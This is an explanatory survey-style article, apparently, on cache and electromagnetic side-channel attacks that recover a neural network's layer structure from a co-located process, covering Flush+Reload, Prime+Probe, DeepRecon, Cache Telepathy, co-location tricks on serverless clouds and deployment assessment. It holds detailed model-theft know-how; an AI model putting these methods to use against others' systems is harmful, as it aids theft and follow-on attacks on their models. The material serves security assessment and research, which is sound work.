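# Hardware side-channel attacks that recover a classifier's structure or weights from a co-located process

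## What a model leaks when it runs on a shared machine

A hardware side-channel attack on a machine-learning model recovers information about the model from how its computation uses the machine, such as how long memory reads take, which parts of a cache fill up, and what traffic crosses the memory bus. The attacker does not need the model's answers. In the co-located form of the attack, the attacker is an ordinary program on the same physical machine as the program that runs the model, called the victim. The two programs may belong to different customers of a cloud provider or to different users of one computer.

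*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts such attacks by whether the attacker touches the hardware or works through software, and by whether he only observes or also interferes. A co-located attacker works through software and mostly observes. He pushes some of the victim's data out of the caches, which slows the victim slightly but doesn't change what it computes.

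### Structure and weights

The usual target is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are sequences of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a block of numbers and passes the result to the next. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last produces one score per category.

ResNet-50 is a standard example. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) sets out its design in a single table. The network starts with a convolutional layer, which slides 64 small grids of numbers ("filters") across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. A pooling layer then shrinks the image. The next 16 blocks have three convolutional layers each, with more filters per layer as the network deepens. Another pooling layer follows, and then a fully connected layer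 with 1,000 outputs. The convolutional and fully connected layers total 50. Each block also has a shortcut, a connection that adds the block's input to its output.

Everything in that description is part of the model's structure. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) include in the structure the number of layers, their types, the connections between them, and each layer's size settings and activation function (the simple non-linear step that follows the weighted sums). Many papers call this structure the architecture or the hyperparameters.

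The weights are the numbers inside the layers, and their values are set during training. *resnet50*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source library PyTorch, lists 25,557,032 weights for ResNet-50, in a file of 97.8 MB. It also offers two sets of weights for the same structure. The network's top answer is right for 76.1% of images on the ImageNet benchmark with one set and 80.9% with the other. So an attacker who recovers the exact structure still lacks the classifier. Small structural details matter too. In each downsampling block, PyTorch's version moves the stride, the step by which a filter advances, to a different layer from the one in the original paper, which improves accuracy according to the documentation.

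### Caches, memory and buses

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system stops other processes from reading. A core is the part of a processor that executes instructions. One chip has several cores, so an attacker's process and a victim's can run on the same chip at the same time.

Main memory is slow compared with a processor core, so the chip keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are smaller and faster. The sizes below are for a four-core Intel Core i5-3470 processor and come from Yarom and Falkner (2014), *FLUSH+RELOAD*. The read times, in cycles (ticks of the processor's clock), are typical figures from Liu, Yarom and colleagues (2015), *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*.

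| Store | Which cores use it | Size | Time of a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 cache (L1) | one | 32 KB for data, 32 KB for instructions | about 4 cycles |
| Level 2 cache (L2) | one | 256 KB | between L1 and L3 |
| Level 3, the last-level cache | all four | 6 MB | about 40 cycles |
| Main memory | all four | gigabytes | more than 150 cycles |

A read checks L1 first, then each lower level of the memory hierarchy until it finds the data. An ordinary program can time how long this takes. Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 reads from L1 and 100,000 from main memory. Virtually all the L1 reads took 44 cycles, including measurement overhead. More than 98% of the main-memory reads took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took under 200. A read from the last-level cache takes a few dozen cycles more than one from L1, which is still much faster than a read from main memory. One timed read is usually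 enough to tell whether a piece of data was in the cache.

The last-level cache is well suited to spying for two reasons. All cores share it, so the attacker doesn't need to run on the victim's core. On the Intel processors in these two papers, it is also inclusive, which means that it holds a copy of everything in any core's L1 or L2 cache, and that evicting a line from it removes the line from those caches too. A process on one core can therefore evict a line from another core's private caches without access to them.

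On the Intel chips that Liu, Yarom and colleagues describe, a ring-shaped bus links the cores and the last-level cache to the memory controller, which handles traffic with main memory, and to PCIe, which connects graphics cards and other devices. A neural network keeps these links busy. ResNet-50's weights, for example, are about sixteen times the size of the 6 MB cache in the table, so the processor has to fetch most of them from main memory again on every run.

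Encrypting memory traffic hides its values but not its access pattern. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone who physically probes an accelerator's memory still learns which addresses the accelerator uses and whether it reads or writes them. A trusted execution environment, a processor mode that keeps a program's memory encrypted and closed to the operating system or cloud host, can also leave this pattern exposed.

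### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

Two techniques use the timing gap to spy on a victim process. In both, the attacker puts part of the cache into a known state, lets the victim run briefly, and then times his own reads to see what changed.

Flush+Reload needs memory that the attacker and victim share, which is routine. When two processes use the same library, the operating system normally loads one copy of the library's code and lets both read it. Some systems also scan memory for identical pages and merge them, a practice known as de-duplication. Neither process can change what the other reads, but because they share one copy in memory, they also share its cached copy, and each can time a read to tell whether that copy is in the cache.

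A round has three steps:

1. The attacker flushes one cache line, a 64-byte piece of the shared memory, out of every cache.
2. He waits.
3. He reads the line back and times the read. If it is fast, somebody has used the line in the meantime, presumably the victim; if it is slow, nobody has.

The attacker needs to be able to run code on the machine and read the shared library, but needs no special privileges. If the victim's access coincides with the attacker's reload, the attacker misses it. Waiting longer before each reload makes this rarer but makes the timing of events less precise. Processors also sometimes load data before knowing whether the program needs it, and the attacker can mistake these loads for real accesses.

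Yarom and Falkner tried the technique on GnuPG, an encryption program. The version they attacked processed its secret key one bit at a time, performing a squaring for every bit and also a multiplication whenever the bit was 1. Anyone who can see the order of these operations can work out the key. By observing a single signature or decryption from another process under the same operating system, they recovered on average 98.7% of the key's bits. From a separate virtual machine (one of several simulated computers that a cloud provider runs on one physical machine), they recovered 96.7%. Both tests ran in a laboratory on otherwise idle machines, which made the recovery rates higher than they would be on busy ones.

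Prime+Probe does not need shared memory. A cache is divided into sets, and each line of memory can go in only one set. On the i5-3470, each set of the last-level cache holds 12 lines. The attacker fills a set with his own data (the "prime"), waits, then times how long it takes to read that data back (the "probe"). A slow probe means someone else's data has pushed some of his out of the set.

Liu, Yarom and colleagues applied Prime+Probe to the last-level cache because they thought Flush+Reload, which relies on shared memory, would fail in real clouds. Virtualisation vendors advised against sharing memory between virtual machines, and the team knew of no cloud provider that ignored the advice. Their attacker must run on the same processor chip as the victim but doesn't need to share memory or a core with it.

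Prime+Probe gives a noisier signal than Flush+Reload. Many lines of memory compete for each cache set, so a slow probe may reflect the code of interest, unrelated data belonging to the victim, or a third program. The attacker also has to read a dozen lines where Flush+Reload reads one, and must first work out which of their own addresses land in the same set, because the system hides the physical layout of memory.

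*Side-Channel Security*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology (Gruss and Czerny, 2025), describes the trade-off in terms of granularity, since Flush+Reload monitors a single cache line and Prime+Probe a whole cache set. Flush+Reload also depends on a flush instruction, which code in a web page, for instance, cannot use. The lecture collects measured speeds for two programs that cooperate to pass messages through the cache. After error correction, Flush+Reload carried about 2,400 kilobits per second and Prime+Probe about 600. A spy should expect lower speeds from either attack because a victim does not cooperate.

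A neural network is exposed for much the same reason as GnuPG was, but it mostly reveals its structure rather than its weights. The structure determines which library routines run, in what order, and how many times each loop inside them repeats. DeepRecon, the attack that Hong, Davinroy and colleagues present in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), lists a network's layers by watching the routines that each type of layer uses. Yan and colleagues worked out layer sizes by counting repetitions inside matrix multiplication. A weight's value usually leaves no trace, because multiplying by 0.2 uses the same instructions and addresses as multiplying by 0.7. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues conclude that shared caches and GPU cores leak a network's structure but not its weights.

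### Watching without querying

Hong and colleagues assume an attacker who runs a process on the same machine as the victim's and monitors the shared hardware while other people use the model. The attacker never queries the model, whereas most attacks on models with secret internals work by sending inputs and studying the outputs.

A cache attack works only while someone else is running the model, because a model that sits idle in memory executes no layers and leaves nothing to observe. The attacker does not need to choose the inputs or know what they are, since an ordinary network runs the same layers for every image. One run can be enough. Hong and colleagues report reconstructing two well-known networks after observing a single pass of an input through each. An attacker can also observe the model during training, which runs the layers too.

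Limiting queries and logging suspicious ones does not stop this kind of attack, because the attacker sends none. Hong and colleagues describe a hypothetical malware author who wants to get past an antivirus program built on a neural network. Repeatedly dropping test files on the victim's machine would risk discovery, so he persuades the victim to install a browser extension that monitors the caches while the antivirus program does its normal work. He then trains a stand-in model with the same structure on public samples and refines his malware against it on his own machine. Hong and colleagues offer this scenario only to motivate the research.

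The attacker observes the model without querying it, but may query it afterwards. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) concerns a different attacker, one who physically taps a device's memory and PCIe buses. That attacker recovers the structure passively, but must also be able to submit inputs and see results in order to craft inputs that fool the model. In the search that Yan and colleagues set out to shorten, the attacker has the victim model label a synthetic data set, then trains candidate structures on those labels until one predicts well enough.

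### Why the structure alone is worth having

Security researchers call a model a black box if the attacker knows nothing about its internals and a white box if the attacker knows both its structure and its weights. Adnan Siraj Rakin, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, calls it a grey box if the attacker knows only the structure. Knowing the structure makes three kinds of attack easier.

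An attacker may want to copy the model. Yan and colleagues describe an extraction attack in which he sends the model his own inputs and trains a new network on its answers. The method assumes he already knows which structure to train. Rakin argues that a thief's realistic aim is functional equivalence, which means the copy gives the same outputs as the original on the inputs he cares about. Its weights can differ from the original's.

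Knowing a model's structure also helps an attacker craft inputs that the model gets wrong. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) inferred a network's internal attributes, including structural ones, from its answers to queries. This knowledge made their misleading inputs more effective against the network. They used no side channel, but their result is evidence of the knowledge's usefulness however an attacker obtains it.

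Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, which can matter a good deal if the records are medical. The attacker trains several networks with the same structure as the victim's on data he controls, learns how their outputs differ between inputs they were trained on and inputs they were not, and looks for the same difference in the victim's outputs.

An attacker who can't observe a network's structure has to guess it or infer it from queries, and both take a lot of computation. Yan and colleagues put the number of candidate structures for VGG, a common type of network, above 10<sup>35</sup>, and training a single candidate can take hours or days. According to Hong and colleagues, one preparatory step in Oh's query-based method took 40 days of GPU time for 10,000 variants of LeNet, a small network from the 1990s.

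The value of a leaked structure depends on whether the network is custom or standard. A company that designs its own network pays to train and discard many alternatives, and a leak gives a competitor the result of that work. But most deployed models, as Rakin notes, are versions of models from an existing pool, so the attacker tries to identify which one. Learning that a service runs ResNet-50 reveals no trade secret, but it gives the attacker the starting point for the attacks above, which is the main reason for a defender with a standard model to care about the leak.

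Research on these leaks took shape in 2018. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) used physical measurements such as power use and electromagnetic radiation, while *Reverse engineering convolutional neural networks through side-channel information leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) used the memory addresses that an accelerator chip accesses. Cache Telepathy, presented as the first cache attack on modern neural networks, followed in August, and DeepRecon in October. These two attacks no longer required physical access to the hardware.

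## Checking whether the attacker's assumptions hold

Cache Telepathy assumes that the attacker's process runs on the same processor chip as the victim's. It also assumes that the attacker can study the code of the victim's framework (the software, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, used to build and run models) and of the mathematical library beneath it. Yan and colleagues called these "standard assumptions" in 2018. Someone assessing a deployment today can check each one separately, and the answers differ a good deal between a public cloud and a shared workstation.

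### Can an outsider's code reach the same machine?

Most side-channel research assumes that the attacker's program already runs on the same machine as the victim's. In a public cloud, the provider decides where programs run, so the attacker must first find a way onto the victim's machine. The most recent evidence on whether attackers can do this comes from serverless platforms, where a customer uploads a program and the provider starts and stops copies of it, called instances, as demand changes.

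Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, studied Google's serverless platform, Cloud Run. They used three accounts of their own, one as the attacker and two as victims, in three American data centres. They told hosts apart by reading the processors' clocks, and passed signals between instances through the hardware to confirm that two instances shared a host.

Launching many instances mostly failed to get the attacker onto the victim's hosts. The attacker started 4,800, but in four of the six combinations of data centre and victim account, none shared a host with the victim. Cloud Run tends to place each account's instances on a particular set of hosts, and the attacker's set usually differed from the victim's. In the other two combinations the sets overlapped, and the attacker shared hosts with 81% and 100% of the victim's instances.

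The team then exploited Cloud Run's load balancing. When demand for a service is repeatedly high, the platform spreads its instances beyond the preferred hosts, so the attacker created that demand. Each victim ran 100 instances, and in two data centres the attacker now shared a host with at least 97% of them. In the third and largest, where the team counted about 1,700 hosts, the attacker shared a host with 61% of one victim's instances and 90% of the other's. Each attempt cost $23 to $27. In Cloud Run's newer environment, which runs each instance in a small virtual machine, the attacker shared a host with 41% to 97% of a victim's instances.

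Even the low co-location rates are enough for an attacker trying to steal a model, because every instance of a service normally runs the same network and the attacker needs to share a host with only one. With the improved method, the attacker shared a host with at least one instance every time.

Co-location can be hard to achieve because providers often limit new accounts, for instance to ten instances per service, and raise the limit only after months of steady use. Placement rules can also change. The team reported these findings to Google in August 2023, and Google classed them as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

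Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) later got much the same result on a different provider. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, they tested Microsoft's Azure Functions on its pay-per-use plan in one region. The victim's account ran a single function, and the attacker's account ran 64 small applications. The attacker's applications covered 230 machines on average and shared at least one host with the victim in all five trials. The whole Azure study cost less than $25.

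Azure showed no preferred hosts for an account and started the same function on different machines each time. This may offer little protection. In simulations by Shao and colleagues, a scheduler that placed work completely at random was easy to defeat, because an attacker who launches enough functions eventually has one running on every machine. The team tested only co-location and did not extract anything.

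The evidence for ordinary rented virtual machines is older. In 2009 and 2015, researchers probed the network of Amazon's EC2 to get onto the same machines as chosen victims. Zhao and colleagues consider those methods obsolete because providers now isolate each customer's network. For a serverless deployment, though, an assessor should assume that a determined outsider can share the machine unless the customer pays for a dedicated host.

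The attacker does not have to be another cloud customer. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone with an ordinary login to a shared computer can attack its other users, and that an attacker without a login can disguise a program as something harmless and get the victim to install it. A university server is an example of the first case, and a laptop app is an example of the second. Their own example, a browser extension, is less convincing for their attack, DeepRecon, which uses Flush+Reload. A browser does not give an extension's scripts the flush instruction or direct access to the victim's framework library. An extension would have to use a different cache technique or persuade the user to install a native program as well.

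### Does it share the chip, the core or the GPU?

Cloud providers generally stop different customers from using one physical core at the same time, so an attack that depends on a core's private caches fails between customers. Cores on the same chip still share a last-level cache, but a server can have two processor chips, each with its own last-level cache, so an attacker and victim on the same machine may not share one.

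An assessor also has to find out which processor does the model's arithmetic. Cache Telepathy monitors matrix multiplication on the CPU. Yan and colleagues justified this by noting that Facebook relied heavily on CPUs to run its models, and that most of the machine types Amazon offered for running models were CPU-based. That argument is weaker now that large language models run mainly on GPUs, although a classifier the size of ResNet-50 can run on either.

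Moving the model to a GPU removes Cache Telepathy's signal but perhaps not DeepRecon's. DeepRecon monitors functions in the part of TensorFlow above the hardware-specific code. Hong and colleagues argue that the CPU calls these functions whichever processor does the multiplication, so the order of the layers would still leak.

### Does it share library pages with the victim?

Flush+Reload depends on the cloud merging identical memory pages between customers, which is now the least accurate of the 2018 assumptions. Yan and colleagues wrote that public clouds widely merge such pages, although Liu, Yarom and colleagues had earlier known of no provider that did so between customers. More recently, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) state in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* that clouds disable merging between customers and that Flush+Reload therefore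 no longer works there.

Sharing is still the default within one operating system, and Hong and colleagues note that this holds for Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. A cloud customer can recreate this situation by accident if he runs other people's code, such as a plug-in or a user's submitted job, beside the model on his own virtual machine. The provider's separation between customers doesn't protect him in that case.

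### Does Prime+Probe survive on a busy cloud server?

Without Flush+Reload, an attacker on another account is left with Prime+Probe. According to Zhao and colleagues, Amazon considers this kind of attack on the last-level cache impractical in its paper on the security design of EC2. Most laboratory results come from quiet machines, so they don't show whether the attack is practical in the cloud. When the team tried existing methods on Cloud Run, the methods broke down for three reasons.

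Noise from other programs was one obstacle on Cloud Run. They touched a given part of the cache 11.5 times per millisecond, against 0.29 times on a quiet laboratory machine. An attacker finds the addresses needed for a cache set by trial and error, and another program's memory access at the wrong moment spoils the trial. The best existing method found a working group of addresses 98.8% of the time in the laboratory and 56.0% of the time on Cloud Run. Another well-known method fell from 98.5% to 3.2%. Running the methods between three and five in the morning hardly helped.

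The cache design had changed too. Since the Skylake-SP generation, Intel's server chips have had a non-inclusive last-level cache, so evicting a line from it may leave the victim's private copy in place. But these chips also keep a shared directory of what the private caches hold, and when an entry is evicted from the directory, the private copy is evicted too. The team primed and probed the directory instead, as some earlier researchers had done.

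The third problem was that the best existing method would have needed an estimated 14.6 hours to prepare to watch the whole cache. Cloud Run cuts off a request after an hour at most, some other platforms do so after 10 to 15 minutes, and the victim's instance may disappear sooner.

Most of the team's remedies increased speed, since a faster measurement gives other programs less chance to interfere. They ruled out most unsuitable addresses early and searched the rest more efficiently, which cut the preparation to 2.4 minutes. They also read the lines of a cache set in parallel, so that the attacker recovered quickly after each disturbance. To find the relevant part of the cache, they looked for accesses at regular intervals, which occur when the victim runs a loop and touches the same code repeatedly. This regularity stands out from the background even when the individual accesses do not.

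They tested the complete attack on 52 pairs of containers (programs packaged with their libraries) that already shared a host. They also ran the victim, an outdated version of the OpenSSL encryption library known to leak. They picked up a signal in 47 pairs and recovered on average 68% of the bits of the secret number used for each signature, with 3% of those bits wrong. An attack took about 19 seconds.

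In a follow-up article, *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) write that cloud vendors remain sceptical, and they present their results as a refutation. They are right about the channel itself, since information crossed from one customer to another on a commercial platform. But the 2024 experiment targeted encryption code, so applying the result to a classifier requires some extrapolation.

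Some features of neural networks help the attacker. Matrix multiplication consists of regular loops, as the OpenSSL signing code does, and a network repeats the same layers on every run, so the attacker can combine many observations, whereas the OpenSSL code used a fresh secret number for each signature. But finding layer sizes requires counting how often the loops repeat, and a few missed or spurious accesses could give a wrong size. The Cloud Run hosts used Skylake-SP and its close successor. On the next generation, Ice Lake-SP, the researchers tested only the preparation step, on a quiet machine of their own. It is reasonable to treat recovering the structure of another customer's model as feasible, but not to use the OpenSSL success rates to predict how often it would work.

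### Does it know the framework and its version?

An attacker can usually find out how the victim's software library works. TensorFlow and competing frameworks are open source, as are the common math libraries OpenBLAS and Eigen. Intel's MKL is closed source, but Yan and colleagues reverse-engineered it. The attacker must also know which version the victim runs, because the monitored functions are at different locations in different builds. Hong and colleagues, for example, used a specific pre-release of TensorFlow 1.9.

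The OpenSSL experiment gives some idea of how much it helps an attacker to know a library's layout. In the team's tests, an attacker who knew the layout had to search only 896 places in the cache, and he found the right one 94.1% of the time, in about six seconds. Without that knowledge he had to search 57,344 places, but still succeeded 73.9% of the time, in about three minutes. A private or unusual build of a library therefore slows the attacker but doesn't stop him, though the delay may matter on a platform where instances run for only minutes. These figures don't include the time he would need to work out what the unfamiliar code does.

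### Does it have ordinary or administrator rights?

The cache attacks need only ordinary rights. On Cloud Run, the attacker was a normal customer who could upload programs and send requests. The attacker couldn't use the larger memory pages that make finding addresses easier, because the platform doesn't offer them. Withholding administrator rights won't stop these attacks, though it is good practice for other reasons.

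Some attacks discussed under the same heading need much more access. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) groups co-tenants with other machines on the same infrastructure, and cites TunnelS, which copies the contents of a GPU's memory. TunnelS requires modified drivers on another host, which no ordinary customer process could install. The paper also cites Hermes, which reconstructs a model by reading traffic on the PCIe bus and requires access to that bus. An assessor who reads that a "co-tenant" can steal weights should check what rights the attack assumes the co-tenant has.

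The reverse case is a trusted execution environment, where the customer distrusts the machine's operator, so the assessor has to assume an attacker with full administrator rights.

### Can it tell when the victim is running?

On Cloud Run, the attacker made the victim run by sending it requests, but the victim spent only about a quarter of its running time in the code of interest, so the attacker had to scan repeatedly to catch it. An attacker who triggers a model this way leaves requests in the victim's logs. However, a modest number of ordinary-looking requests may not attract attention, so a defender can't rely on spotting them.

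If other people use the model steadily, the attacker can wait for their queries. Hong and colleagues monitor a TensorFlow function that runs once per query to tell where one observation ends and the next begins. A private model that runs for a few minutes each night is much harder to observe, particularly if the platform may run it on a different machine each time.

### Is there a list of candidate models?

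The attacker's job is easier when the target uses a known architecture, as most deployed models do. Hong and colleagues extracted structural features from 13 well-known networks and trained a second model to recognise which network, or family of networks, a set of observations came from.

A custom network defeats attacks that match a model against a catalogue of known architectures, but not attacks that work out its structure from side-channel measurements. Cache Telepathy calculates layer sizes this way. For a VGG network running on OpenBLAS, Yan and colleagues narrowed the structure to 16 possibilities.

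### Matching attacks to deployments

The table lists the main requirements of each attack discussed so far. The Cloud Run attack is included only for comparison, since it targeted encryption code.

| Attack | Where the attacker must be | Shared library pages | Knowledge of the victim's software | Rights | Requests to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon (Hong and colleagues) | Process on the same machine, sharing a cache | Yes | Framework and version | Ordinary | None |
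| Cache Telepathy with Flush+Reload (Yan and colleagues) | Process on the same chip; model on the CPU | Yes | Framework and mathematical library | Ordinary | For the later search among candidates |
| Cache Telepathy with Prime+Probe (Yan and colleagues) | Process on the same chip; model on the CPU | No | Framework and mathematical library | Ordinary | For the later search among candidates |
| Cloud Run attack on OpenSSL (Zhao and colleagues) | Process on the same chip, any core | No | Library layout, which speeds up the search | Ordinary | Yes, to make it run |
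| TunnelS (as Jain and colleagues describe it) | Another host with access to the GPU's memory | No | Little, because weights sit in memory in a regular layout | Control of drivers | None |
| Hermes (as Jain and colleagues describe it) | Physical access to the PCIe bus | No | Little, for the same reason | None on the machine | None |

Customers of a public cloud don't share memory pages with each other, which rules out DeepRecon and the Flush+Reload version of Cache Telepathy, but not the Prime+Probe version. If the model runs on a CPU in a shared serverless platform with a common library, the default settings meet that version's assumptions, though the attacker still has to deal with noise and reach the right host. On a computer with several users, the assumptions of all three cache attacks on models hold as soon as somebody logs in. Calling the assumptions "standard" is therefore fair for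 a shared workstation but an overstatement for the commercial clouds that Yan and colleagues had in mind.

### Attacks that need physical presence

Hermes belongs to a different class from the cache attacks because its attacker doesn't have to run a program on the victim's machine. Other attackers in this class measure power use or pick up electromagnetic radiation from the chip. These attacks depend on getting close to the hardware, so separating tenants or using a dedicated host doesn't prevent them.

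Until recently, "close" mostly meant a sensor on or beside the device. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, NDSS 2026) extended the distance with ModelSpy, an attack that recovers a network's structure from the electromagnetic signals of the GPU running it. In the best case, the attack works from six metres away, even through walls, according to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026). Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* gives a best-case accuracy of 97.6% for the layer structure and describes an attacker walking down a hallway with the equipment in a backpack.

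If a workstation is beside a public corridor, the assessor should consider who can stand on the other side of the wall. A cloud customer can't inspect the data hall, so it has to rely on the provider's physical security. A model inside a device that the company sells is the most exposed, because the attacker can buy the device and open it.

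## Recovering the order of layers from cached library code

A framework such as TensorFlow runs a different function for each type of layer, and running a function brings its instructions into the cache. An attacker who shares the library can use Flush+Reload on the first instructions of each function to see which type of layer has just run. By repeating this while the network processes one input, the attacker can list its layers in the order they ran.

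For DeepRecon, Hong and colleagues chose eight TensorFlow functions that each reveal one attribute of the network. They correspond to convolutional, fully connected, max-pooling and average-pooling layers; two activation functions (ReLU and softmax); bias additions, which add a constant to a layer's output; and merges, which combine two branches, as ResNet-50's shortcuts do. TensorFlow calls each function once for every instance of the corresponding layer or operation, so counting the calls should give the number of instances.

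### How accurate the counts are

The team tested 13 well-known image classifiers, running the attacker and the victim as ordinary programs on one Ubuntu machine. Each short attack covered a single query, and the team averaged the results of ten attacks. They measured the error by adding up the differences between the observed and true counts of eight attributes.

The average error was 1.1 out of a true total count of 62 for VGG19, and 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet-50. When the attacker watched ten consecutive queries, the errors were 2.3 and 2.9, so longer observation didn't help. These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives slightly different averages of 2.6 and 3.1.

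The appendix covers the other 11 networks, and some of its errors are much larger. For ResNet-101 the attacker counted 98.7 merges on average where the paper lists 32, and for ResNet-152 he counted 151.7 instead of 50. For InceptionV3 he saw only 62.9 of 76 ReLU activations and 86.9 of 94 convolutional layers. The monitored function may also do other work in those networks, or some layers may bypass it. Either explanation is more likely than random noise, because the short and long attacks gave nearly identical wrong counts. An attacker could still recognise a known network despite such errors, since his own copy of ResNet-101 would produce the same inflated count, but the errors would mislead him if he tried to reconstruct an unknown network from the counts alone.

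Random errors also occur. Flush+Reload is known to miss calls made during the reload. Hong and colleagues also attribute errors to other programs, which can push the function out of the cache after the victim calls it and before the attacker checks. They found no pattern in these errors over ten runs, so the attacker can't filter them out by rule, and the recovered list changes from run to run even though the network stays the same.

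### From a noisy list to a named network

The attacker can correct many errors because designers build networks from standard blocks. In VGG16, each block ends with a max-pooling layer. The recorded list had five max-pooling layers, with two, two, three, three and three convolutional layers in the blocks they ended, followed by three fully connected layers. This matched VGG16 without errors. The attacker could not use the list to distinguish two published versions of VGG16, C and D, which have the same layers in the same order.

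ResNet-50 was harder. Four of its 16 blocks have a fourth convolutional layer, on the shortcut. In the run Hong and colleagues print, one block is missing a convolution and some of the other convolutions appear out of order. An attacker who knows the ResNet family can still work out what each block must be, because the family has only two kinds of block, but an attacker without that knowledge would have no reason to think anything was missing.

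Hong and colleagues also automated the identification by training decision trees (classifiers that apply a series of simple tests) to identify a network from its eight counts. They recorded each of the 13 networks 50 times, then repeatedly trained on four fifths of the recordings and tested on the rest. The paper emphasises the best tree, which was right every time, but the average accuracy was 90.5%, which is a better guide to what an attacker with one recording can expect. Average accuracy rose to 99.4% when the trees identified only the network's family, such as VGG or ResNet. The numbers of ReLU activations, merges and convolutional layers were the most informative counts.

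A decision tree can only output one of the 13 network names it was trained on, so it would mislabel a custom network without any sign of the error. The attacker would have to notice that the counts didn't match the named network.

DeepRecon can't read weights through the cache, but an attacker who uses it to identify a network can still get most of the weights if the network was adapted from a public one. Developers often keep most of a public network's weights and retrain only the last few layers. TensorFlow runs a particular function for each layer that training updates, so an attacker who watches the training can tell which layers the developer left unchanged. The attacker can then download the weights of those layers from the public original.

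### Reconstructing a network outside the catalogue

In *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) set out to recover custom networks. NAS stands for neural architecture search, in which a program tries many structures and keeps the best. Their attack also uses Flush+Reload on framework functions, but it records the time of each call as well as the function called.

Timing helps reveal a layer's size because running time is roughly proportional to the number of multiplications the layer performs. The attacker times layers of many sizes on similar hardware beforehand, then looks up an observed time to see which sizes could have produced it. Timing can also distinguish ordinary convolutions from depthwise ones, which take different amounts of time even though PyTorch used the same function for both. A depthwise convolution processes each channel (one of the parallel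 grids of numbers passed between layers) separately.

A list of calls doesn't show how the layers connect. If the list contains an addition, two branches must meet there, but the attacker can't see where they split. The attack therefore has two steps:

1. The attacker generates every set of connections that could have produced the list. A pooling layer takes one input and an addition takes two, which rules out many arrangements.
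2. He assigns sizes to the layers from the recorded times, starting at the input, and discards any arrangement in which one layer's output doesn't fit the next layer's input or the final output has the wrong size.

The first target was MalConv, a malware detector that reads a program's raw bytes. MalConv sends the data through two convolutional branches and multiplies their outputs. The recorded list was consistent with 20 sets of connections, and the size checks ruled out all but the correct one.

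The second was ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image classifier produced by an automated search. It has too many layers for the attacker to try every arrangement, so he looked for recurring sequences of up to nine operations and treated them as blocks. This gave nine candidate blocks and 180,224 possible networks. He then used the recorded times, the number of calls to the matrix-multiplication library and the size rules to eliminate all but one. For example, one depthwise layer made 143 calls, roughly one per channel. Designers usually choose an even number of channels, so the attacker considered 142 and 144, and the correct number was 144.

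Hong and colleagues report 0% error for both targets. They counted the changes needed to turn the recovered diagram of connections into the true one, and added up the differences between the recovered and true layer settings. Both totals were zero, so the attack recovered the exact structure. The figure doesn't cover the weights, so an attacker would still have to train the copy. It also isn't a success rate over many attempts or networks.

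The attack also depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. He must have the same version of the framework as the victim and similar hardware, and his table of times must include the true layer sizes. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, he also knew the search space, which is the set of building blocks the search program could use. These are variations on MobileNetV2, the network from which ProxylessNAS-CPU descends, so he had some information about the network's family, although the team stresses that he didn't know it. The paper's comparison of computing time also overstates the attack's advantage. It compares 12 hours of ordinary processor time with 40,000 GPU hours, but those GPU hours were spent finding an earlier network, NASNet. The reported search for ProxylessNAS took 200 GPU hours, starting from an existing design.

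When the attack fails, it may leave several candidates or none. If the attacker misses a call, or an unfamiliar layer runs through a function he isn't monitoring, the list has a gap, and the sizes on either side may not match. If they match anyway, he gets a plausible but wrong network. Hong and colleagues expect the method to work on GPUs once the attacker has measured new times, but they present no GPU reconstruction. One difficulty is that a framework normally hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting, so the time between two calls on the CPU may not match a layer's running time.

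Hong and colleagues had separate virtual machines in mind, but Flush+Reload no longer works between customers of a public cloud. The result now applies mainly to users or containers that share one operating system and one copy of the library.

### Matching cache traces without a shared library

Without a shared library, the attacker has to use Prime+Probe, which doesn't show which function the victim ran. GANRED (Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava, 2020) avoids this limitation by comparing whole traces, which are recordings of cache activity over time.

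The attacker records a trace of the victim's network, then builds a second network and records its trace too. He extends and adjusts the second network to reduce the root-mean-square error between the traces until they match. He doesn't need to know which library function causes which pattern, because the same functions produce the same patterns in both traces.

GANRED recovered the exact structure of AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. All four are plain sequences of layers without shortcuts, so these results don't show how well it handles a network like ResNet-50. The method also requires the attacker's software to run each layer in much the same way as the victim's does. If the victim uses a layer type the attacker hasn't considered, or runs different software, none of the attacker's candidates should match well. The attacker could detect this failure because the error would stay high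 whatever layer was added.

### Attacking compiled models

Many models no longer run through a general framework. Instead, a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or Glow turns the trained network into a standalone program with its own arithmetic code. The attacker then has no shared library to monitor, and can't study the program's code in advance because it differs from one model to the next.

In *DeepCache* (2024), Liu, Yuan and colleagues argue that these differences defeat all the earlier cache attacks, including GANRED. A compiler may produce quite different code for the same layer in two networks, so the attacker can't build a matching network one layer at a time. Their attack, also called DeepCache, exploits the optimisation that causes the problem.

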